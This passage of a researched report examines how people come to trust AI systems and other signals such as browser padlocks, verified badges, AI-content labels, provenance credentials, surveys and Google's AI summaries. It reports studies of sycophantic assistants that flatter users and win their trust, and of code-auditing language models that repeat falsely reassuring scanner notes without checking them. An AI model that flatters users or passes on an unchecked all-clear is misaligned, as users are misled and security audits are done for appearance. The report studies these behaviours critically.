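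*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants who talked to a sycophantic model trusted it more, with greater confidence in its capability, reliability and integrity. The paper warns that this preference for sycophantic models could give developers an incentive to build them.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed topics with an ordinary assistant, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one or one with an "objective" persona. They gave the objective assistant an average of 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one, a gap of about half a point after statistical adjustment. But on average, participants also trusted the ordinary assistant more than either sycophantic one, so extra sycophancy didn't increase trust. Perhaps the ordinary assistant was already as agreeable as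 people wanted.

People trusted the objective assistant less, but it still influenced them. Compared with people who used the ordinary assistant, its users became less favourable to the statements they discussed. They also talked to it for about as long, averaging 3.57 exchanges to the ordinary assistant's 3.38.

Neither set of trust ratings shows how many wrong answers people accept. Counting accepted wrong answers is also an awkward way to measure the effect of sycophancy, because the mistake often starts with the user. For example, someone who has misread a contract might ask a chatbot whether their reading is right, and stop checking when it says yes. A chatbot's agreement is evidence that a user is right only to the extent that it would have disagreed if the user were wrong. An experiment on this kind of over-reliance would need to give people false beliefs that they could check, then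 compare how many they kept after talking to a sycophantic assistant or a neutral one.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may be content to rely on Claude because they don't want to learn how to write it. Anthropic accepts that people may reasonably trust an AI system they can't check, as they trust a doctor or an encyclopedia, provided the source is reliable and their trust would change if its reliability did. This standard is very close to calibrated reliance.

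In the versions of its Model Spec published in 2025, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, hedging every answer makes the right ones slightly worse. OpenAI also tells its models not to let a user's opinions change the factual content of an answer, and not to encourage emotional dependence.

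None of the measurements of stated confidence shows that models comply with these norms. The results for GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that those models fell short on calibration, but all three are older than Anthropic's constitution, and their results may not apply to current models. A proper test would compare a current model's expressions of doubt with its errors, on easy and hard questions. It would also measure how users respond, because well-placed doubt prevents over-reliance only if they check the answers the model is unsure about or reject the wrong ones.

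## Badges, padlocks, scores and labels as substitutes for checking

Besides a system's tone and fluency, people rely on signals that someone else has attached to a source, such as a browser padlock, a "verified" badge or a label. Relying on such a signal can be a sensible way to save effort. It is more sensible when honest sources show the signal much more often than dishonest ones do. Statisticians call the ratio of these two rates the likelihood ratio.

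Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of online shops are fraudulent, and that 90% of honest shops show a padlock but only 10% of fraudulent ones do. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9. By Bayes' rule, a padlock raises the odds that a shop is honest from 9:1 to 81:1, so about 1.2% of shops with a padlock are fraudulent. Now suppose padlocks become easy to get, and 98% of honest shops and 90% of fraudulent ones have them. The ratio falls to about 1.09, and about 9.3% of shops with a padlock are fraudulent, close to the 10% among all shops.

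| | Padlocks hard to get | Padlocks easy to get |
|---|---|---|
| Honest shops with a padlock | 90% | 98% |
| Fraudulent shops with a padlock | 10% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.09 |
| Share fraudulent, with a padlock | 1.2% | 9.3% |
| Share fraudulent, without a padlock | 50% | 36% |

A customer who trusts every shop with a padlock, and no others, will accept 10% of fraudulent shops if 10% of them have padlocks, and 90% if 90% do. The customer's over-reliance rises ninefold between the two cases, although their habit hasn't changed. So if fakes deceive more people, that doesn't necessarily mean people have become more trusting.

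When padlocks are easy to get, a missing padlock loses less of its value as a signal than a displayed one does. Even then, 36% of the shops without a padlock are fraudulent, so a warning on those few shops would be more useful to customers than a badge on all the others.

### The browser padlock

Browsers have shown a padlock on encrypted sites since the early versions of Netscape in the 1990s, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). The padlock means the browser has a secure connection to the site, so nobody else can read or alter what passes between them, but it has never meant that the people who run the site are honest.

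Encrypted connections were once so rare that Internet Explorer showed an alert when a user had one, according to Google, quoted in Chrome Unboxed. By May 2023, 97% of the traffic in Google's Transparency Report was encrypted, according to SlashGear's *Why Google Chrome Is Replacing Its Unnecessary Lock Icon*. Google's announcement of the replacement, quoted in 9to5Google, said that nearly all phishing sites (sites that imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords and card details) also displayed the padlock, which marks an encrypted connection. The FBI had been telling people since 2019 not to trust a site because of its lock icon, as iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reports.

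In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark measured how much people relied on the browser padlock. They showed 1,880 American Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. With a padlock in the address bar, 74% said they would probably continue with an order. The figure was 53% with a neutral "tune" icon, which people associate with settings, and 50% with no icon.

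Nearly all of this difference came from people who mentioned the padlock when they explained their judgement. Of those, 89% would have continued when it was there and 17% when it was missing. Among people who didn't mention it, the figures were 63% and 61%. But nobody was spending real money, and the questions about security may have drawn attention to the padlock. In an older study that von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite, every participant in a simulated banking task entered a password even after the researchers removed the padlock. In another, more people clicked on phishing links or typed passwords into phishing sites when the browser showed signs of a secure connection.

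Google justified dropping the padlock icon partly with the finding that only 11% of participants understood it. The 11% were those who expected a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections. So most participants knew the padlock meant a secure connection but also read too much into it.

Chrome 117 replaced the padlock with the tune icon. Users who click the icon can still open a panel about the connection, which may preserve some of the misunderstanding. In the Google study, a panel saying that the connection was secure made people more willing to continue with the order, although it revealed no more about the shop's honesty than the padlock did.

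### Verified accounts, automated ratings and familiarity

Twitter's blue tick originally meant that the company had confirmed who owned an account of public interest, not that the owner's posts were true. Tavish Vaidya and colleagues tested whether people confuse the two in experiments with 748 and 2,041 participants (*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, 2019). When the account was unfamiliar, the badge had no significant effect on whether people would share a tweet or act on it, which suggests that people don't rely on every badge they see.

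Twitter's blue tick helped people tell a company from an impostor until November 2022, when Twitter began selling it for $8 a month without changing how it looked. Within days, an account with a blue tick posing as the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was now free.

An automated credibility rating is closer to what readers want to know, because it concerns the story itself. In *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators on the Detection and Spread of Misinformation under Social Influence* (2022), Zhuoran Lu and colleagues showed people news stories with or without an AI model's prediction of whether each story was true. People moved their beliefs towards the prediction whether or not it was correct. The rating's value therefore depends on how often the model is wrong, which readers seldom know.

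Familiarity can act as a trust signal even though nobody issues it. People are more likely to believe a statement they have met before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition made false statements, such as that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots, seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. Repetition is some evidence of truth when many people reach the same view independently, but very little when one person uses a program to post a claim under a thousand names.

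A familiar voice used to be much stronger evidence of who was speaking, because few people could imitate one convincingly. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid report that listeners took a cloned voice and the original for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised AI-generated voices as such only about 60% of the time. A parent who sends money after a call in a child's cloned voice may be no more trusting than parents were 20 years ago.

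### Labels for AI-generated content

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act also provides for them. These labels indicate how an image was made, but they don't show whether the accompanying claim is true. A newspaper can use a generated picture to illustrate a true story, for example. Real photographs can also be published with false captions.

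Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people distinguish between an image being AI-generated and the claim beside it being false. Their 1,354 participants in the EU and the United States judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and real or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-generated image, and a third saw posts where some AI-generated images had no label and some real photographs had one.

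| | Effect of labels in the feed on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | believed less |
| True claim, AI-generated image | believed less |
| False claim, real photograph | believed more |
| True claim, real photograph | no detectable change |

The intended benefit was small. People rejected 84.9% of the false claims with AI-generated images when the image had a label, and 82.1% when it didn't. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this difference was only just statistically significant. People kept relying on the labels when some were wrong. Among those who saw only correct labels, 67% wrongly said they had noticed AI-generated images without a label.

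These participants used a label about images to judge claims. This was a mistake in the experiment, which was designed so that half of the claims were true whichever kind of image they had. It may be less of a mistake outside the laboratory. If most realistic AI-generated news images on a platform accompany false claims, the label is evidence against the claim. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough true claims with such images and had to rewrite captions to make them true. But they were searching fact-checking sites, where false claims are overrepresented, so their difficulty doesn't reliably show how often people see true claims with these images.

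Labels on some images may also make people too ready to accept unlabelled ones. Researchers first described this "implied truth effect" for fact-checking warnings, and it persists even when participants have read an explanation of the labelling policy, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for it with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts and asked whether the event in each picture had really happened. Six of the images were AI-generated or AI-altered, and two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six.

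The labels reduced belief in the images that carried them by about nine points on a scale from 0 to 100, whether the label was "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Belief in unlabelled images rose by about two points, with increases of 2.4 points for real photographs and a statistically insignificant 1.1 points for AI images. The study was too small to establish that these two increases differed.

Some increase in confidence was justified. Half of the 12 images were real, compared with six of the nine unlabelled ones (67%). A viewer who knew how the labels worked, and couldn't otherwise tell real images from fake ones, should have become 17 points more confident that an unlabelled image was real. The participants had reason to adjust by less, because they didn't know what share of the fakes had labels and could also judge the pictures themselves. Even so, there is little sign here that people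 read too much into a missing label.

The same estimates suggest that a platform has to label more than about 18% of fakes to lower average belief in them, if a label lowers belief in a fake by nine points and its absence raises belief in each unlabelled fake by two. This assumes the two-point rise stays the same however many fakes have labels. The average may also leave out the worst cases, because people who intend to deceive are the most likely to avoid the label.

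*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two larger survey experiments with 11,044 participants in total, reports the same two side effects. Partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and labels lowered belief in posts whose claims were true. However, a study of AI labels on news headlines, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found no effect on unlabelled headlines. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports that in an experiment by Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang with 433 participants, labels lowered trust in true science posts but raised it in false ones. The higher trust in false posts conflicts with the findings on images, where labels made people more sceptical of false claims.

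### Provenance credentials

A provenance credential is a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A camera, an editing program or an image generator writes the record and signs it cryptographically, so that others can detect later changes to the record. The signature can't reveal unrecorded events or establish that the scene is true, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, so a staged photograph can have a valid credential.

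*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a credential as evidence "when present and silent when absent", because its use is voluntary and screenshots and most uploads remove it. A missing credential becomes stronger evidence of a fake as more genuine photographs carry one. If 5% of genuine photographs had credentials and no fakes did, a missing credential would raise the odds that a photograph was fake by only about 5%. If 95% of genuine photographs did, it would make those odds 20 times as high, and an honest photographer with an old camera would come under suspicion.

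Researchers at Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, see this danger. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) want the industry to prevent people from discrediting authentic media that lack credentials. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear real. For example, someone could discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial change to it with an AI tool, so that platforms label it as AI-modified. Young and colleagues suggest showing where an image was edited, and think it best to show the public only high-confidence results.

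The reliability of a credential also depends on the software that verifies it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-generated image that a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved verification tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither reported that the certificate had been revoked. The team also changed the recorded location in a Google Pixel photograph without a tool detecting it. An official image from Arizona passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file.

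Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the system yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The coalition adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026, but the researchers say the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. These faults matter more if a platform reduces the record to a badge, because a reader who sees only a tick has to trust the tool and can't open the full record, where they might notice an implausible date or an unknown signer.

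### Software that accepts an all-clear

AI systems can also rely on another tool's output without checking it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied language models that look for security flaws in code using notes from a scanning program. They falsified some of the notes to indicate either that the code contained a necessary safety check or that one was missing. The study covered 16,572 audits across 11 model configurations from four vendors.

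False reassurance lowered the share of real flaws that several models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced any model's accuracy. Models typically responded to an alarm by going to the relevant line and finding the check that was supposedly missing, whereas they more often repeated reassurance without checking further. Most models disputed false alarms more often than false reassurance.

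The models made these errors mainly because they didn't check the notes. When Liu and Gao asked one model to verify each note, it refuted about three-quarters of the false claims of both kinds. Telling models to be careful during the audit didn't reliably help. Verifying the notes in a separate step beforehand raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

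The researchers made the notes false on purpose, so the results don't show how often real scanning tools mislead models. They do show a risk for anyone who uses such a system. A programmer who sees only the verdict "safe" may assume that the model has examined the code, when it has partly repeated the scanner's claim. In that case, the model's agreement with the scanner provides little more evidence than the scanner's claim alone.

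### Cheaper signals or greater reliance

AI has made some signals easier to fake. The cloned voices are direct evidence of this, and Golaszewski and colleagues make the same point about images that appear to show real people, events and documents. But supporting the claim about adoption also requires evidence that people give such signals more weight as AI spreads, and the label experiments measure that weight at only one time.

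Pawelczyk and colleagues compare their German experiment, from April 2025, with an American one from December 2023, which is the nearest thing to a measurement over time. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations in the later experiment and 0.14 in the earlier one. People may have come to take the label more seriously, although the margins of error overlap and the experiments used different images in different countries. Only the German experiment mixed real photographs with the fakes.

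There are also signs that people can be too suspicious of photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Many believed that even the real photograph was synthetic. People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was genuine. The experiment didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its picture. Labels on the AI-generated images did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the pictures' origin.

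## Whether people who use AI more trust it more

In the United States, where most of the surveys below were conducted, AI use has risen steeply since 2024, while stated trust has mostly stayed flat or fallen. If adopting AI made people more trusting, trust should have risen too. Frequent users do report more trust than other people, but that may be because trusting people start using AI sooner.

### Use rose and stated trust did not

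Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026. In the poll, 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. But 21% thought they could "trust the information generated by AI" most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% a year earlier.

In these figures, the people who use AI and the people who distrust it must overlap. Even if everyone who gave a trusting answer also used AI for research, 30% of adults would still have used it for research without trusting it most of the time, or about three in five of those who used it this way. The rise in use may be somewhat overstated, because the trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026) show that the list of activities changed between the two polls and that the share giving no answer about their use fell from 11%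 to 4%.

Other surveys show a similar pattern with different questions. In one, Gallup asked, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (wording from Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but up from 21% in 2023, when Gallup first asked the question. Gallup interviewed 3,270 adults for the 2026 survey from 4 to 11 May.

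Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 for *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Of these, 49% said they "ever use" an AI chatbot, whereas 33% said in August 2024 that they had "ever used" one. The older wording also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so the change in wording probably doesn't explain the increase.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the largest rise in use. It describes an online survey of 5,154 adults from 5 July to 1 August 2026. The researchers set quotas and weighted the answers to match the population but did not draw a random sample.

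| | Use or familiarity | Trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 2025 to 2026 | used AI for research: 37% to 51% | can trust AI information most or almost all of the time: 22% to 21% |
| Gallup | call themselves knowledgeable about AI: 64% to 70% (2024 to 2026) | trust businesses to use AI responsibly: 31% to 27% (2025 to 2026) |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 to 2026 | chatbot use: 33% to 49% | a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly: 8% to 8% |
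| Rutgers, 2024 to 2026 | used a major AI tool: 50% to 72% | confident that AI acts in the public interest: about 46% in both years |

Average confidence in the Rutgers survey stayed flat, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Chatbots are very unlikely to have become less reliable for Democrats and more reliable for Republicans, so people's answers seem to have partly reflected their politics. Such answers are weak evidence of whether people would check a chatbot's summary of a lease.

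### What a question about trust measures

Only Quinnipiac's question is about what AI systems produce. The others are about companies or the public interest, and a person can think that chatbots are usually right but that the firms behind them are reckless. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) instead measures whether people trust particular AI brands to "do the right thing".

People who trust AI more can also worry about it more. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 50% of the first group were also "very concerned" about AI, compared with 31% of the second. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 72% of Americans, and 78% of those who used AI most often, supported pausing or slowing its development.

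Young adults show the same split. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that people under 30 use AI more than older people but are also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. Gallup found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Yet 26% of the youngest generation in Quinnipiac's poll trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, slightly more than the average.

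The answer options also affect how much trust a survey appears to find. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025 about how much they trusted information provided by AI. Half had "some" or "a lot" of trust, but only 5% had "a lot", so a headline could use the same survey to report widespread trust or almost none. "Only some of the time", the most common answer in Quinnipiac's poll, doesn't necessarily indicate distrust. A careful user who relies on a chatbot for recipes but not for case law could give that answer, and so could someone who relies on it for both.

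People also use many sources that they don't trust much. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 adults from 29 July to 10 August 2026 for *State of the Facts 2026*. It found that 11% got information about the government from an AI chatbot at least once a day, while only 7% trusted chatbots a great deal or quite a bit for that purpose, the lowest figure for any of the 15 sources. The gap was much wider for social media, which 42% used daily and 12% trusted. Public television and radio were the most trusted source, at 27%, but only 19% used them daily. Convenience evidently has a large influence on what people read and watch, and there is no reason to expect chatbots to be an exception.

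In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Their use of it doesn't show that they trust it, though they may still be able to choose how closely they check its output.

### How often people say they check

People who trust AI only sometimes should check its answers sometimes, but the available figures on checking come from weak sources. F-Secure (2026), a company that sells security software, reports that 29.9% of users regularly check a chatbot's answers, 34.6% sometimes do, and 35.5% rarely or never do, although 89.5% said that checking was mostly or fully their own responsibility. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, a press release carried by the National Law Review, reports that only about 12% of AI users rarely or never verify the information AI gives them, a third of F-Secure's figure. It also reports that 17.4% of AI users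 always verify, compared with 14% of daily users.

The difference between 12% and 35.5% is a reason for caution about the whole method of asking people how often they check. Words such as "regularly" and "rarely" have no fixed meaning, and people who consider checking their duty have a reason to overstate how often they do it. The lower figure for daily users fits the claim that people check less with use, but the gap is only a few percentage points and the comparison is between different people. "Always" is also a poor standard, because verifying every answer, including the spelling of a word, is probably a waste of time.

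F-Secure attributes the gap between responsibility and checking to automation bias, arguing that accepting an answer is easier than verifying it. That may be right, but people may instead have sensibly decided that most answers aren't worth checking. The survey can't distinguish these explanations without data on what was at stake and whether the answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave knew which answers were wrong, and their participants still followed most of the wrong ones they looked at. Claude Code users approve nearly every single-action prompt, but most of those actions are probably harmless.

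People who report low trust in AI on a survey may not check its answers much either, because someone who believes chatbots are wrong a fifth of the time still has to decide which answers to check.

When people do check, they mostly search the web. In the National Law Review's press release, 72% of AI users turned to Google to fact-check an AI answer, and only 46% opened the sources the AI had cited. In the AP-NORC survey, 37% said they first searched the internet to find out whether news about the midterm elections was true, while 4% went first to a chatbot. But 60% of adults in the Pew survey said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Some people who believe they are checking an AI answer are therefore comparing it with another AI answer, which is a weaker check if both draw on the same pages.

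AP-NORC also asked about trust signals. Only 9% said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual if an AI bot or agent had verified it, the lowest figure for any of 12 characteristics. The figure was 29% for having seen a photograph or video and 49% for verification by scientists. Taken at face value, this means few people would accept an AI system's endorsement as a substitute for checking. But people may not behave as they say they would. When Zhuoran Lu and colleagues showed people an AI model's predictions about news stories, their beliefs moved towards the predictions, including the wrong ones.

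### Whether use builds trust or trust leads to use

NORC found a steep relationship between use and trust. It asked about use three times in 2025 but about trust only in November.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults, April 2025 | Share of adults, November 2025 | Some or a lot of trust, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 21% | 80% |
| Weekly | 12% | 16% | 73% |
| Occasional | 23% | 26% | 56% |
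| Never | 51% | 38% | 20% |

NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, with familiarity building confidence. The table also implies that about 15% of people with some trust in AI never used it, compared with about 60% of everyone else. These figures fit equally well with the explanation that people decided whether to use AI based on how much they already trusted it, and that using it changed nobody's trust.

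Distrust certainly keeps some people from using AI. In the Pew survey, 45% of people who didn't use chatbots said distrust of their accuracy was a major reason, and another 30% said it was a minor one. Lack of interest was a more common major reason, at 60%. People may cite distrust to justify a decision they made for other reasons, but it would be surprising if everyone who cited it did so.

Trust should change differently under the two accounts as AI spreads. If use alone determined trust, each group in the table would always have had its November level of trust, and the growth in use between April and November would have raised overall trust from about 43% to about 50%. If selection explained everything, overall trust would stay the same, and average trust among users would fall as less trusting people started using AI.

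Quinnipiac's flat figures fit selection better than an effect of use, but they don't settle the question. Its question sets a higher bar for trust than NORC's, so the expected rise would be smaller, perhaps three or four percentage points, about the size of the sampling error. Growing hostility to AI could also have cancelled out an effect of use. Over the same year, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The polls are evidence against a large effect of use on stated trust, but they don't rule out a small one.

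Surveys that follow the same people over time would better show whether using AI makes people trust it more. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, as Gallup did for its 2025 survey, but the comparisons above are between overall percentages from different years, so they can't show whether the people who started using AI in between became more trusting. Researchers would need to measure people's trust before they started using AI and again some months later, then compare the change with that of people who hadn't started. Workers whose employers have just made AI compulsory would be especially informative, because their trust in AI didn't determine whether they started using it.

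An experiment can avoid selection bias by assigning people to conditions at random. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, did this with 1,491 American adults in March and April 2024. About half read three short texts about AI, covering GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The rest read about scientific work in the same three areas that didn't involve AI, covering how babies learn language through rhythm, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of romantic love. Everyone then rated how much they trusted each advance.

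| | Trust in the AI advance compared with the other one |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.75 standard deviations lower |
| Medicine | 0.23 standard deviations lower |
| Relationships | 1.22 standard deviations lower |

The experiment shows that these readers trusted the AI advances less. It doesn't show that learning about AI lowers trust in it, because no participant rated the AI advances without first reading about them. A person could have trusted AI more after reading the text on cancer detection and still have given it a lower rating than the ovarian cancer treatment received.

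The word "trust" also means different things in the two groups. Trusting a finding about babies means believing it, but a reader who doesn't trust Replika may believe the whole article and simply dislike the idea of a romance with a chatbot. This probably explains part of the very large gap for relationships. It fits Nikolova and Angrisani's finding that the perceived benefit to society accounted for more of that gap than any other factor they measured.

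Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* also reports that the results did not depend on how much people already knew about AI or science. If familiarity increased trust, the gap might have been narrower among people who had followed AI closely. But only 49 of the 744 people in the AI group rated their awareness in the top two of five levels, and following news about AI is different from using it. The paper calls for studies that track trust over time.

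### Whether experience makes people more careful

Reliance on AI may rise and then fall as people gain experience with it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn proposed that people who know nothing about AI avoid its advice, people who know a little follow it too readily, and people who know a lot fall somewhere in between. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They tested the idea on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden.

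Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some or all of the aircraft's features were obscured. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

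They also gave each participant a score for their background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% for people with scores in between, and fell to 16% for people with the highest scores.

The fall at the top is less secure than these numbers suggest. The paper's published coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1, the top of the scale, but the highest score in the sample was about 0.9. At that score, the same equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The equation also puts the peak at a score of about 0.42, while the average was 0.23, so most participants were on the part of the curve where more background went with more switching. (The raw averages peak earlier, close to the typical score.)

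These percentages also combine switches to right advice with switches to wrong advice, so they don't measure over-reliance. People with extensive background might have switched less because they rejected more of the wrong advice, more of the right advice, or both. The researchers could only measure people's background, not assign it, so some other difference between programmers and everyone else might explain the curve.

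The result also dates from 2023. "Experience" meant having done some programming, or having used particular applications and recognised them as AI. The decline in the curve depends on people learning where AI fails as they gain experience, but today a person can use a chatbot for hours every day without knowing anything about how it works.

More recent surveys give some reason to doubt that using AI teaches people much about it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%. Guessing would produce about the same score if people had to answer every item. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that use increases confidence much faster than knowledge. The survey can't establish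 that use caused the confidence, though, because confident people may be more willing to use AI.

Trust also does not clearly decline among people who consider themselves well informed. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share who trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time rose from 12% among those who said they knew hardly anything about AI to 19% among those who knew "just some" and 26% among those who knew "a good amount", then levelled off at 25% among those who knew "a great deal". The Greek teachers who were confident with technology were also among the least likely to challenge a harsh grade from AI.

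If Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge makes people most receptive to AI advice, and daily use teaches people only a little about AI, then many frequent users may remain highly receptive however long they use it. Testing this would require measuring what new and long-standing users know about AI and how many planted errors they accept.

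## How defaults and institutions extend reliance to new AI systems

Someone who stops checking one chatbot mainly affects themselves and the people who depend on their work. The habit of not checking spreads through a society only if it reaches people who never chose to use AI and extends to systems nobody has had time to test. Sociologists described how trust can spread this way long before chatbots existed.

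Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust, in which people see a risk and decide to take it, from confidence, in which they don't consider an alternative, as when someone leaves home in the morning without a weapon. He also argued that modern societies depend on trust in whole systems, such as money, whose workings most people can't inspect. Anthony Giddens made a similar argument about what he called expert systems. An airline passenger can't assess the engineering, so they rely on the airline's reputation and the cabin crew's calm.

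Barbara Misztal's 1996 work on trust includes a form that is closer to habit, an unspoken assumption that keeps daily life stable. Rannisto and Vainionpää (2025) build on this tradition in *Trust-Affording Action*. They describe trust as a normally unnoticed part of routine, which people consider consciously when something goes wrong or something new appears, and which then becomes routine again. They also cite Lynne Zucker, who distinguished trust based on past dealings from trust based on institutions, certificates and rules. Users have no past dealings with a new AI system, but they can still trust it because an institution's name is attached to it.

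### AI answers above search results

Since 2024, Google has shown an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many results pages, where people already look first. Users see it without having to install it or decide to trust it.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary.

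| Share of visits to a results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The kind of search may explain part of this difference. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types "when did Finland join the EU" may not need to click on anything, while a person searching for a shop by name probably wants to visit its site. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a regression analysis that also covers a month of browsing by 900 Americans, likewise associates the summaries with fewer clicks, but this doesn't establish that the summaries caused the difference.

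In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen tested the effect of Google's AI summaries by recruiting over 1,000 people to install a browser extension, which hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. Their ProMarket article reports that a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches with no click at all by 34.5%. In Pew's data, the click rate was 47% lower on pages with a summary, so the summaries may cause most of that gap. The default changed what people did, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports no improvement in how satisfied they said they were.

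Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean over-reliance. If a summary correctly answers the question, visiting the source would waste time. People also clicked a link on only 15% of the results pages without a summary, so many of them must already have been relying on the short extracts under each link. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, the registered plan for an experiment of this type, lists link clicks, time on the results page and activity on the sites people visit afterwards, none of which would show whether people had believed a wrong summary.

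The click rates limit how often people could be checking summaries against sources. On about 91% of visits to pages with a summary, people did not go directly to any page it cited or any result below it. Some will have checked in another way, such as with a second search. But most errors will get past people unless they are very good at guessing which summaries to doubt. The stakes aren't always low. One audit cited in *Investigating Click Behaviors* found summaries on 84% of the results pages for baby care and pregnancy.

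In Pew's data, 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. A row of sources may reassure readers that somebody could check the answer, even if they don't check it themselves. Nobody has tested this in the browsing data, because a test would require showing people the same summary with and without its sources.

The summary's position at the top could be a useful signal of its quality. Google says that it shows summaries where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". If it withholds the doubtful ones, readers have some reason to believe whatever appears at the top. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* points out that Google doesn't publish its criteria or thresholds, so readers can't tell how useful the signal is or notice when it gets worse.

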